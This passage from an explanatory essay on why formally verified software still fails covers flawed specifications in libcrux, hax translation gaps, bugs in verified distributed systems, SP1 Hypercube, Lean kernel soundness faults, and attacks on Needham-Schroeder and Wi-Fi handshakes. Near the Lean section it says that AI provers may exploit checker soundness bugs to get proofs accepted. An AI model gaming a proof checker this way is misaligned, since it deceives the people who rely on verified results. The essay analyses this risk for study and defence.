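| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two formulas disagree on every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10 bits, but on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs when d is 11 bits. Symbolic Software incorrectly states that they disagree on every input for all the values of d that ML-KEM uses. Testing any single input would have revealed the error at the smaller sizes, but testing only 0 and 1 at 11 bits would have missed it.

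The second error was in the specification of ML-KEM encryption. The algorithm stores polynomials in two forms, as ordinary coefficients or as the output of a transform that makes multiplication faster. It has to reverse the transform before adding a transformed polynomial to an ordinary one. The specification left out this inverse transform in one of the two places that need it, so it added polynomials in different forms. Running the official encryption test vectors through the specification would almost certainly have exposed both errors.

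The third was a false lemma (a supporting statement in a proof) that a function for extracting 12-bit numbers returns only 0 or 1. Twelve-bit numbers go up to 4,095. The fourth was a definition of multiplication in the ML-DSA proofs that multiplied the first number by itself, so 3 times 5 came out as 9.

### Why no proof failed

In the two ML-KEM specification errors, the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. The errors survived because the build settings made F* "admit" the relevant module, which means accepting it without checking its proofs. Nobody can prove that correct code matches a specification that differs from it, so a serious attempt at the proof would have failed and somebody would have had to find out why. Symbolic Software therefore seems mistaken in arguing that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition.

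The false lemma survived for the same reason. It was in a module that the build treats as slow and admits by default. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated check that turned full verification on. Cryspen's status document listed the module as verified for correctness, even though a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning F* had not fully checked it.

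The multiplication error is different. The build's list of modules to verify fully includes those that depend on this definition, but a setting hides the definition from the solver, the program that searches for proofs. The solver instead uses several unproved statements that describe ordinary multiplication. These contradict the definition they are supposed to describe, but they may well be true of the real processor instruction, so Symbolic Software goes too far in concluding that every proof built on them is worthless. Multiplying 3 by 5 with the definition would have revealed the mistake.

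### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan (2026) responded for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* on 12 February, before Kobeissi had published the four errors in specifications and proofs. He wrote that Cryspen had not verified all of libcrux, that the repository documented what it had verified, and that the library was still a pre-release. Users also have to trust the compiler, the translation tools and F* itself. He took responsibility for the byte-order bug, which was in a code path that his test machines did not run.

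He also described nine years of experience with HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F* code. In that time the team twice found errors in the library's high-level specifications. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified C code that supported the verified parts. This is good evidence that proofs can remove many bugs from the code they cover, and it confirms that experts write wrong specifications. Cryspen's verification work on ML-KEM also helped uncover a timing flaw in other implementations that could reveal a private key.

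The most disputed claim in the reply is that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software responded by citing the two ML-KEM specification errors and the false lemma. Whether these refute Bhargavan's claim depends on what counts as code. None of the four errors in specifications or proofs made the released program compute a wrong answer. But Kobeissi is right that someone who relied on the status document would have believed in a proof that nobody had checked.

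Bhargavan wrote that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software found that the default settings skip the slow modules. Both could be true if the automatic check runs with the default settings. It would then pass without checking the false lemma.

Much of the public argument was about how each side behaved. Symbolic Software complained in its first post (2026) that Cryspen had fixed the byte-order bug without disclosing it, and later that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes a critic who found Kobeissi's behaviour disproportionate and Cryspen's unobjectionable. On 4 March, Cryspen merged fixes for two ML-DSA bugs and credited the discoverer. Later that month it published an advisory for hpke-rs, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*,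 that credits Kobeissi with reporting the counter bug. Bhargavan told The Register that Cryspen "did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly takes Kobeissi's side.

### Five types of failure and a four-step audit

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types according to where they occur relative to the verification boundary. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises them:

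- **Platform code:** a processor-specific instruction behaves differently from the model in the proof. The byte-order bug belongs here.
- **Calling code:** the code that uses a verified function omits a required check or handles an error badly.
- **Incomplete specification:** the specification is consistent but omits something that users need, such as a rule that each message has only one valid form of signature.
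- **Connecting code:** a mistake occurs where developers join verified parts together, such as using the wrong variable.
- **Specification or proof:** the specification is wrong, or the build accepts a false proof without checking it.

Testing the specification can find the third and fifth types. Some published proofs about security protocols have also omitted a property that users needed.

Kobeissi's audit method has four steps and needs only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. The auditor first finds the verification boundary by searching for annotations and build settings that exclude code from checking. The second step is to compare the specification with the published standard, especially its constants, transforms and claimed ranges. The third is to confirm that the proofs reach the solver, and the fourth is to compare the public claims with the build settings. The second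 step would reveal the decompression constant, and the third would reveal the unchecked module that let the false lemma go undetected.

Kobeissi compares Cryspen with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which also uses verified cryptographic code. He finds the same five types of failure in both projects but thinks that AWS manages them better. Its projects claim proofs for only parts of the library, check those proofs on every change and keep machine-readable records of what they have proved on each platform. The ML-KEM implementation mlkem-native also publishes a document about the scope, assumptions and risks of its proofs and asks readers to report missing risks.

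This comparison mainly shows that Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes its guarantees more clearly. In slides from May, AWS (2026) lists 191 proofs about mlkem-native's C code and 36 about its assembly code. Both sets cover memory safety and type safety, but only the assembly proofs also cover functional correctness. C code with a wrong decompression constant could therefore still pass all 191 proofs.

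Conformance tests could find that kind of mistake. Symbolic Software (2026) later built a set of 78 ML-KEM tests, each labelled with a type of bug and a section of the standard. libcrux passed the 54 that could run on it and skipped the other 24. The results are useful evidence about the Rust code, but the tests could not have detected the errors in its specification because they run only the code.

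### When the proof is about a different program

Even with a good specification, F* checks a translation of libcrux's Rust code, produced by a tool called hax, rather than the code itself. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of gap in this process and demonstrates them with five programs. The translation can change what the code means, the proof library can assume an operation exists without defining what it computes, and a programmer can add facts that nobody has proved.

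One program prepares a secret key for Ed25519, another signature standard. It should set the top bit of the key to 0, but a deliberate mistake sets it to 1. The next line uses a hax command, `assume!`, to state that the bit is 0. Rust ignores the command, but F* treats it as a fact. In F*, the bit is now both 0 and 1, and because anything follows from a contradiction, F* accepts every later proof in that function. A simple test for this problem is to try to prove that 0 = 1 just after the assumptions. If the proof succeeds, there is a contradiction.

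Another demonstration uses the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of its numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The proof library specifies only that a rotation returns a 32-bit number. According to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), a program that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would pass the same proofs. Running the proofs on such a program would reveal the missing clause in the specification. Using standard test vectors as well is worthwhile, because they would reject the program.

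A third program behaves differently depending on compiler settings. hax assumes that the program stops if a sum is too large for its number type, as Rust's debug builds do. In release builds, which people normally deploy, the sum wraps around and the program continues with a wrong number.

These programs show what hax can miss, but they aren't bugs in libcrux. F* fully accepted three of the five, and the other two failed because of an unrelated solver limitation. Kobeissi notified the maintainers before publishing. He also found that hax gives real guarantees for simple arithmetic and for loops with a fixed number of steps.

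### Auditing specifications with language models

People are starting to use AI systems to write specifications, which will require much more of this checking. In one experiment in *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), an AI agent wrote specifications for all 25 functions of a hashing library and proofs for 11 of them. The files compiled and the proof tool accepted them, but the specifications of two functions did not describe an error case correctly. According to the paper, this does not show that the library is unsafe.

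In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tried to audit specifications on a larger scale. They took 500 real software problems, mostly bug reports, and used AI agents to produce a formal specification, a corrected program and a proof for each. In one problem, a chart's edges cut off part of the data. The specification requires every point to lie inside the chart's bounds and at least one point to touch each side. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by drawing bounds a million times too wide.

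Several checks on these specifications are automatic versions of the tests above. The original, faulty program must fail to verify, and so must most variants of the corrected program that differ from it by a single operator. Language models then act as adversaries. Some look for inputs on which the specification disagrees with the repaired software, which would mean the specification is too strong. Others try to write a wrong program that still verifies.

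In a separate experiment, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 had to write specifications from only the problem description and the existing code. Three language-model auditors judged each one on five properties:

- The precondition doesn't exclude inputs that the correct program should handle.
- A correct program can satisfy the specification.
- No faulty program can satisfy it.
- Every assumption about existing code is true.
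- It covers all the behaviour that the problem requires.

A specification passed if a majority of the auditors accepted it on all five properties. On average across three proof tools, only 56% passed. Specifications failed on the last property, which Ma and colleagues call faithfulness, 42.5% of the time, but only 3.9% could be satisfied by a faulty program on the functions they covered. The model usually described individual functions well but left out other functions that also had to change. Testers who check specifications against wrong programs should therefore include some that fix only part of the problem.

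The model solved no more problems when it wrote its own specification than when it had none. With a specification from the benchmark, its success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1%.

Ma and colleagues call the auditors' verdicts "evidence rather than proof". The auditors are language models and may miss a counterexample. A rejection can be stronger evidence than an approval, because the auditors run candidate programs through the proof tool, and if a wrong program verifies, anyone can repeat the check. An approval means only that most of the auditors found no fault they considered serious enough for rejection, and all three may misread a vague request in the same way.

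## Testing the unproved code and the proof checker

A proved program with the right specification can still fail because of the unproved code around it, as lean-zip did when its parser passed an absurd size to Lean's runtime. The proof checker may also have accepted an invalid proof. These faults need different tests. Chance events, such as a lost message or a badly timed crash, can expose a fault in unproved code, and a fuzzer can imitate them, but a fault in a proof checker rarely matters until somebody builds a proof to exploit it.

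### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system keeps its data on several computers, which have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems of this kind that had machine-checked proofs. All three were research prototypes:

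- IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol to make a group of servers behave like a single server.
- Verdi does the same job with a different protocol, Raft.
- Chapar stores values under names and promises causal consistency, which means that nobody sees an effect without being able to see its cause.

The researchers read the code and the specifications, wrote down which assumptions might be false, and tested them. They built a fuzzer that interfered with the network and the disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs that people had reported in unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

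| Where | Bugs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Nine crashed or hung servers; several lost data or returned wrong results |
| Specification | 2 | A faulty version of the system could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could report unverified programs as verified; one stopped the prover from running |

Most of the shim bugs came from assuming that the network or the disk is more reliable than it is. Chapar's servers, for example, sent updates to each other over UDP, an internet protocol that may lose, repeat or reorder messages, but the algorithm assumed a reliable network. Suppose one client stores "NA" and then "Request" under the same name. A second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name. If the network then delivers the "NA" update again, the server overwrites "Request" with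 it. A third client can now read "Reply" but find "NA" instead of the "Request" that led to it, which violates causal consistency. Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency is guaranteed if the network has the stated properties. That is correct, but the guarantee depends on an assumption that UDP doesn't meet, just as the PIN device's safety depended on nobody cutting its power.

Most of Verdi's bugs involved crashes. Verdi saved a snapshot of its state after every 1,000 events, but it emptied the old snapshot file before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost the data. During recovery, it also treated any failure to open the snapshot as a missing snapshot, so a temporary error, such as too many open files, could make a server carry on as if the earlier operations had never happened.

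One crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the proved program. A function that lists the entries another server has missed calls itself once per entry. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leader. The proof did not cover how much memory the function needs.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the proved systems, although they searched for them specifically. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs work. A programmer's mistake in proved code survives only if a matching mistake in the specification or the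 tool hides it, whereas a mistake in the unproved shim layer can cause a bug by itself.

The study also concludes that the dangerous code is a few hundred lines at the boundary, a tiny part of the trusted base. This seems right as advice about where to look first, but the researchers excluded the operating system and the hardware from their search, so they could hardly have found many bugs there.

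An earlier study of C compilers had a similar result. Yang and colleagues (2011) used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs and compared the results from different compilers, including CompCert, which has a correctness proof. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the study tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, an average of about 30 per compiler. Two of the bugs were in CompCert. Both studies conclude that proofs remove many bugs but don't replace testing.

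### Testing at the boundary

A tester can check the shim layer without running the proved code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote three small programs that replace Verdi's proved code and call the shim directly. Each program checks one property that the proof assumes: that messages between servers arrive intact, that messages between clients and servers arrive intact, or that the log is intact after a recovery. While these programs run, the fuzzer repeats and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes halfway and returns errors at random, all of which the operating system is allowed to do but rarely does.

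Testing the shim works well because the proof's stated assumptions about it give the tester a precise list of properties to try to violate. There is also little code to test.

The simplest way to test the verification tools is to give them a false statement and see whether they reject it. IronFleet's distribution included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed as soon as it started. The build script stopped reading the verifier's output at a line that counted zero errors, just before the line that reported the crash, so it marked the program as verified and built it. Even a program that asserted "false" passed. Because of a separate fault, the verifier also reported that files had verified without errors if a user interrupted it.

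A team can catch faults like these by adding a deliberately false theorem to every build and failing the build if the tool accepts it. The team should also kill the prover halfway through a run and check what the tool reports. Both tests have to run on the machines that build the deployed program, because a crash may depend on how much memory a machine has.

Together, the toolkit's tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They miss the stack overflow, the interrupted verifier and a specification bug in one of Chapar's example clients, where an assertion repeated the condition of the `if` statement around it and so could never fail. They do detect a weakness in IronFleet's specification, by disabling parts of the program at random and verifying it again. Changing seven lines turned off the code that stops the system from carrying out a repeated request twice, and the proof still passed. IronFleet's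 developers knew that their specification left out this requirement and did not consider it a bug.

### Correct steps that nobody joined together

A boundary can also lie between two proved parts. SP1 Hypercube, from Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly, so others don't have to rerun it. The program consists of instructions from RISC-V, a public standard for processors. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify "the entire core" of the system, covering 62 instructions.

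Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, compares this claim with the theorems. SP1 records each executed instruction as a row of numbers in a table, and a set of equations decides whether the row is acceptable. A typical theorem has this form:

If a row satisfies the equations and its inputs match the machine's state, its outputs match what the RISC-V standard requires for that instruction.

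This theorem covers only one step. A real run has many steps, and each must start where the last one ended. Suppose one row stores 7 in memory and a later row loads 9 from the same address, with no write in between. Each row could be correct on its own, for a machine whose memory contained those values. SP1 has separate mechanisms that link the rows and keep memory consistent, and nobody had proved them correct. Succinct's announcement listed them as assumptions, but a reader who read only as far as "the entire core" would probably have expected a theorem about whole runs.

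The theorems show that SP1 accepts no wrong row, but they don't show that it accepts every correct one. A system that rejected every row would satisfy them all, like the PIN device that refuses every guess.

An official set of RISC-V tests found a bug in this second direction. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests. It failed one because it had never implemented the instruction, and the other because of an error in JALR, which jumps to a computed address. Under the standard, JALR adds two numbers and sets the lowest bit of the sum to 0 before jumping. SP1 left out that last step and checked that the sum was divisible by 4. If the sum was 4,097, SP1 should have jumped to 4,096, which is a valid address. Instead, its prover crashed because 4,097 isn't divisible by 4.

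The JALR theorem has a precondition that the uncorrected sum is divisible by 4, so it doesn't apply to this case. According to a comment beside it, the precondition would be provable in a newer version of SP1. Compilers almost never produce such jumps, so the practical harm may be small, though someone could use one to stop the system from working. Succinct fixed the bug in its next release.

Alex Hicks then used a language model to audit the remaining theorems. An agent listed every theorem with its goal and assumptions, and judged whether each was reasonable under the RISC-V standard. The audit found a theorem about a comparison instruction that required the same number in the row to be both 0 and 1. No row can meet that precondition, so the theorem established nothing. The cause was a copying error, and the equations were correct. The specification for instructions that load two or four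 bytes described loading one byte. Other theorems relied on unfinished proofs, and three instructions had no theorem.

| Type of instruction | Claimed | Complete and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 |
| Memory | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 62 | 51 |

Gunton recommends stating a small number of theorems about the whole system, because it is hard to tell what many separate ones imply together. A tester can start by asking for the theorem about a complete run. If there isn't one, the links between the proved parts belong on the list of assumptions and are good places to attack. SP1's proof files also did not record which version of the software the equations came from.

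### Three Lean releases in eight weeks

All of this assumes that the proof checker is sound. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so a fault in Lean is not surprising. In the summer of 2026, though, people using AI systems found several within weeks of each other.

Lean separates the program that checks proofs from the rest of the system, and anyone can write another checker for the same proofs. Two such checkers are nanoda, written independently in Rust, and lean4lean, which copies part of the official checker's design. A Lean project can contain programs that run while Lean is building it, and a malicious one can interfere with the official checker from inside the same process. For this reason, the recommended way to check proofs from people who might be dishonest is to use a separate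 tool called comparator.

| Release | Found by | Fault in the official checker | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | It did not check some definitions for stray variables | comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | It never checked one part of certain type definitions | An up-to-date nanoda, but not comparator alone or lean4lean |
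| 4.34.0, 14 September | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | The answer to a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | nanoda |
| 4.34.0 | Selsam | It treated an undecided test as a "no" | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 4.34.0 | Selsam | A 32-bit counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Any checker not built on Lean's runtime |

Each fault made it possible to prove False, Lean's name for a statement that is never true, and from False to prove any safety property of any program.

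According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the July 22 fault gave attackers nothing new, because a malicious program running alongside the checker already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. That reasoning is fair for people who follow the advice to use comparator, but less reassuring for anyone who builds a downloaded project and takes the absence of errors as proof. The next fault, six days later, also got past comparator.

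### How a false disproof passed

The Collatz conjecture is a famous unsolved problem. It holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July, Kumar published a Lean "disproof". It skipped no proofs, and both the official checker and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the fault. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation that they had a fix ready an hour after the report.

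The fault was a missing check. A Lean programmer can define a type with a blank to fill in, such as "list of ___", where the blank specifies what the list contains. Sometimes the blank is only a label, and the stored data doesn't depend on it. For example, a type "length in ___" might store a plain number and use the blank to record the unit, so that nobody adds metres to feet.

When a new type uses a labelled type inside its own definition, the official checker makes a working copy of the labelled type with the blank filled in, and checks the copy. If the stored data never mentions the label, the label doesn't appear in the copy, so the checker doesn't check what the programmer wrote as the label. Kumar's proof put a nonsensical expression there. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected it, but a program can send a definition to the checker directly.

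Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression took one component out of a larger value, nanoda didn't verify the name of the type that the component was supposed to come from. The proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda would accept in the position that the official checker never read. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

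A list of axioms would not have exposed this fault, because Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used it to prove 0 = 1 without any axioms. The list did help with a different false proof from the same summer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function for cutting a piece out of a text. For a piece that starts at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. The firm used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then to prove Fermat's theorem. The axiom list showed that the proof used the `native_decide` shortcut, which relies on the compiler, so the proof checker was not at fault.

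### What the developers say about their record

Lean's developers describe each of these faults in the release notes, usually naming the people who found it and linking to the fix. They also made changes beyond fixing the three faults from September. According to Lean (2026), the official checker now checks the rules it generates when somebody defines a new type, and it will not compute numbers larger than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit. Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, the library it uses for large whole numbers, because older versions had bugs that could make Lean unsound in rare cases. A tester listing Lean's trusted base would have needed to include GMP.

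The developers say that all three faults need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for a team that checks only its own work. This is probably right for proofs that people write by hand, but less clear for proofs written by an AI system. A system that has learned to produce whatever the checker accepts could come across a fault while trying to prove something true, and its users may not read the result. Brossard quotes de Moura: "This is going to keep happening. AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs".

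### Why a second checker helps less than it seems to

Suppose each of two checkers accepts one in every 1,000 bad proofs. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that both accept a given bad proof is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. There are two problems with relying on this number.

Programmers copy each other's code and find the same things difficult, so mistakes in different checkers may not be independent. If the second checker accepts one in ten of the bad proofs that the first accepts, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than if the mistakes were independent. Lean's checkers have shared mistakes in this way. Lean4lean had the July 28 fault because its code for handling type definitions was ported from the official checker. In September, nanoda and the official checker accepted the same false proof when both treated an undecided test as a "no".

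The Lean project now tests whether proof checkers accept invalid proofs. In November 2026, its public comparison of checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, ran 36 of them on the same 97 invalid proofs. The official checker, version 4.35.0, rejected all 97, as did nanoda and lean4lean. Six others accepted the same invalid proof, though each rejected most of the rest. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of closely related checkers, so these are probably not six separate mistakes. Many of the tests are based on faults that people have already found and fixed, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that a checker is free of faults nobody has found yet.

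The other problem is that an adversary looks for faults to exploit instead of submitting bad proofs at random. The Collatz proof exploited two unrelated bugs, and to get past both checkers Kumar needed only one fault in each and a way to combine them. Suppose a skilled attacker has a 30% chance of finding a usable fault in any one checker this month. If two checkers have completely unrelated faults and the attacker can combine them, the chance of getting past both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The second checker is well worth having because it cuts the risk by more than two thirds, but 9% is still 90,000 times higher than one in a million.

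Running the same checker twice is much less useful than running two different ones. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes the September fault in which earlier comparisons could change an answer. Affected versions of the official checker created a broken rule for a new type. When they rechecked the exported proof, they created the same broken rule and accepted the proof again. Checkers that built the rule in their own way rejected the proof. A tester choosing a second checker should therefore find out how much of its design comes from the first. Both checkers also have to be up to date, since the Collatz proof passed because the copy of nanoda was old.

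People can also check a proof by reading it. In the wager *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one participant notes that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. He still predicts that a false proof will survive both AI and human scrutiny within a year, and the other participant disagrees. The Collatz proof was an easy case because a short solution to a famous problem makes people suspicious. Few reviewers would be as suspicious of a proof that a file parser never crashes.

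According to the wager, Kumar used the false proof to publicise his company, which relies on Candle, a proof checker he co-wrote. Candle has its own correctness proof, which should rule out missing checks like the one in Lean, as long as Candle's specification and trusted base are correct.

These faults also change where the proof checker belongs in the order of testing. For lean-zip, the checker scored 0.0005, far below everything else, based on a 1% chance of trouble, a harm of 10 and 200 hours of auditing. But rechecking one proof with a second, up-to-date checker might take two hours. If the proof comes from somebody who would benefit from a false one, a 10% chance of trouble is a plausible estimate. With the same harm of 10, the score is 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.5, higher than the 0.2 for the fuzzing run that found lean-zip's bugs.

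## Testing what the attacker is assumed able to do

Even if the proof checker is sound and the surrounding code has no bugs, a proof about a security protocol covers only the attackers that its attacker model describes. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, such as the one in which a phone and a Wi-Fi router agree on an encryption key. The proof usually shows that no attacker of a certain kind can learn the key or pose as one of the parties. Proofs about image classifiers also assume a limit on how much the attacker can change a picture.

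### An attacker defined by rules

Most protocol proofs use a Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the whole network and takes his name from the two computer scientists who introduced him. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, gives a compact definition. The attacker can intercept any message, and he can send any message that he can derive from what he knows by these rules:

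- He knows every message he has seen.
- He can join two messages he knows, and split a joined message into its parts.
- He can encrypt a message he knows with a key he knows.
- He can decrypt a message if he knows the matching key.

The attacker in the model can do only what follows from the rules. He can't, for example, guess a key or change an encrypted message that he can't read. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, defends this assumption of perfect encryption, arguing that no protocol could be secure without it and that the attacks of interest are those that bypass encryption. The assumption is sensible when looking for flaws in the messages themselves, but it leaves out encryption that is strong only when people use it correctly.

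Lowe gives an example of a missing rule. When a message is encrypted with cipher block chaining, a common method, an attacker can sometimes split it into two valid encrypted messages. Lowe states that his own proof does not hold in that case.

A tester can go through an attacker model in the same way and try whatever it rules out or never mentions:

| The model may assume that | What to try |
|---|---|
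| Registered users follow the protocol | Open an ordinary account and cheat |
| Messages arrive once and in order | Drop, delay, repeat and reorder them |
| Each party keeps to one role | Send a party's own messages back to it |
| The protocol runs alone | Run it with the protocols that use its keys |
| The attacker sees only messages | Measure time, power and cache use |

### A registered user who cheats

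In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a public-key protocol meant to assure two parties of each other's identity. Each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a secret key that decrypts it.

The full protocol has seven messages, four of which fetch public keys from a server. Denning and Sacco pointed out in 1981 that an attacker could replay old server messages containing keys that he had since compromised, which timestamps can prevent. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, sets this problem aside by assuming that everyone already has the right public keys. Three messages remain. Suppose that Alice wants to contact her bank, and write "{x} for Bank" for a message x encrypted with the bank's public key:

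1. Alice to Bank: {Na, Alice} for Bank
2. Bank to Alice: {Na, Nb} for Alice
3. Alice to Bank: {Nb} for Bank

Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers used only for this run. Alice chooses Na and the bank chooses Nb. Only the bank can decrypt the first message, so when Na comes back, Alice concludes that she has reached the bank. Only Alice can decrypt the second, so when Nb comes back, the bank concludes that it is talking to Alice.

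Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) supported this reasoning in *A Logic of Authentication*. Their logic derives what each party is entitled to believe after each message, but it does not cover dishonest participants.

Lowe added a dishonest participant. Ivan is a registered user of the same network, and Alice starts an ordinary session with him. He uses it to pose as Alice to the bank:

| Step | From and to | Message | What happens |
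|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Ivan | {Na, Alice} for Ivan | Alice opens a session with Ivan, who reads Na |
| 2 | Ivan, as Alice, to Bank | {Na, Alice} for Bank | Ivan encrypts the same content for the bank |
| 3 | Bank to Alice, intercepted by Ivan | {Na, Nb} for Alice | Ivan can't read the bank's answer |
| 4 | Ivan to Alice | {Na, Nb} for Alice | He forwards it unchanged, and Alice takes it for his own answer |
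| 5 | Alice to Ivan | {Nb} for Ivan | Alice decrypts Nb and returns it to Ivan |
| 6 | Ivan, as Alice, to Bank | {Nb} for Bank | The bank accepts Ivan as Alice |

Ivan now knows both nonces. Needham and Schroeder had suggested that the parties could include them in later messages as proof of identity, so Ivan can send the bank {Na, Nb, "Transfer £1000 from my account to Ivan's"}. He didn't need to break any encryption, because Alice did all the decrypting for him while carrying out each of her steps correctly.

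An outsider couldn't do this. Alice would never encrypt a message with his key, so he wouldn't learn Na and would have nothing to pass on in step 2. The attack therefore depends on whether the attacker model allows the attacker to have an account.

Lowe calls the 1989 analysis an incorrect proof, though its defenders could reply that the attack requires a dishonest participant and that the logic excluded those. Whether or not the proof was correct, it would have been of little use to a bank, which can't assume that everyone its customers talk to is honest.

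### One extra field, and a search by machine

Lowe's repair is to put the responder's name in the second message:

2. Bank to Alice: {Bank, Na, Nb} for Alice

If Ivan forwards this in step 4, Alice finds the bank's name where she expected Ivan's and stops. In 1995 Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe against attacks that don't depend on the encryption method.

He then tested both versions with FDR, a model checker. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. Lowe described Alice, the bank and the intruder as small processes, and gave Alice and the bank one nonce each, so that each could take part in only one run. He put two claims to FDR:

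- Alice never completes a run with the bank unless the bank took part.
- The bank never completes a run with Alice unless Alice was trying to reach the bank.

FDR confirmed the first claim for the original protocol. For the second, it returned the attack in the table, a sequence of eight events after which the bank accepts a session that Alice never asked for. According to Lowe, such tests typically took less than two minutes, whereas the attack had gone unnoticed for 17 years. But FDR could find it only because Lowe had given the intruder an account.

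FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol, but it searched only a system with one Alice, one bank and one run each. A real attacker might combine information from several runs. Lowe addressed this with a hand proof that started from an arbitrary attack on a large system. He worked out which messages the attacker would have to forge and showed that the attacker would never need more than one extra run to obtain them. Any attack would therefore also exist in the small system that FDR had searched. Several attackers working together gain nothing over one, provided that honest parties treat all nonces alike.

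This proof makes its own assumptions, which a tester can try to break. One is that a recipient can always tell the encrypted part of a first message from that of a second. On a real network both are strings of bytes, so the tester should send each in place of the other and see whether the program accepts it.

### Resending one Wi-Fi message

An attacker on a network can also drop messages, and Wi-Fi devices handled this badly for 14 years. When a device, called the client, joins a protected network, the two sides agree on a fresh session key through an exchange called the four-way handshake. Both start with a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the password.

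1. The router sends a random number.
2. The client chooses its own random number, computes the session key from both numbers and the secret, and sends its number to the router.
3. The router computes the same key and sends the client a second key, for messages to the whole group.
4. The client confirms and installs both keys.

Installing a session key means starting to use it to encrypt data. Each packet carries a number from a counter, and these numbers must not repeat under the same key. Installing the key sets the counter to its starting value.

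In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker can make the client install the same key twice. The attacker sets up a copy of the router on another radio channel, with the same hardware address, and relays messages between the client and the real router, but blocks message 4, the client's confirmation. The client has already installed the key and starts sending data packets, numbered from 1. Because the router has received no confirmation, it sends message 3 again, as the standard requires. When the attacker passes this on, the client reinstalls the key and resets its counter, so the next data packet is number 1 again. The attacker never learns the password or the session key.

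Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to this version of the attack because they violated the standard by ignoring a repeated message 3. A conformance test would have failed them and passed the vulnerable clients. Windows and iOS were still vulnerable to a related attack on the separate handshake that renews the group key.

Radio noise can also trigger the fault without an attacker, by destroying message 4. A tester could therefore have found it by dropping that message, recording the client's packet numbers and checking for repeats. The network fuzzer that Fonseca and colleagues built for distributed systems works in much the same way.

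The developers of wpa_supplicant, the usual Wi-Fi client on Linux, had noticed a related bug. Versions 2.4 and 2.5 installed an all-zero key when they received a second message 3. The likely cause was a remark in the standard that suggests clearing the key from memory after installation, so the second installation used the zeros left in memory. The developers fixed this in version 2.6, but they had considered only lost messages, so they did not treat the fix as a security matter or apply it to older versions. Vanhoef reports that an attacker could still trigger the bug in 2.6 by inserting a forged message 1 between the two copies of message 3. He estimated that half of all Android smartphones were vulnerable to the all-zero key.

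### How a repeated counter reveals data

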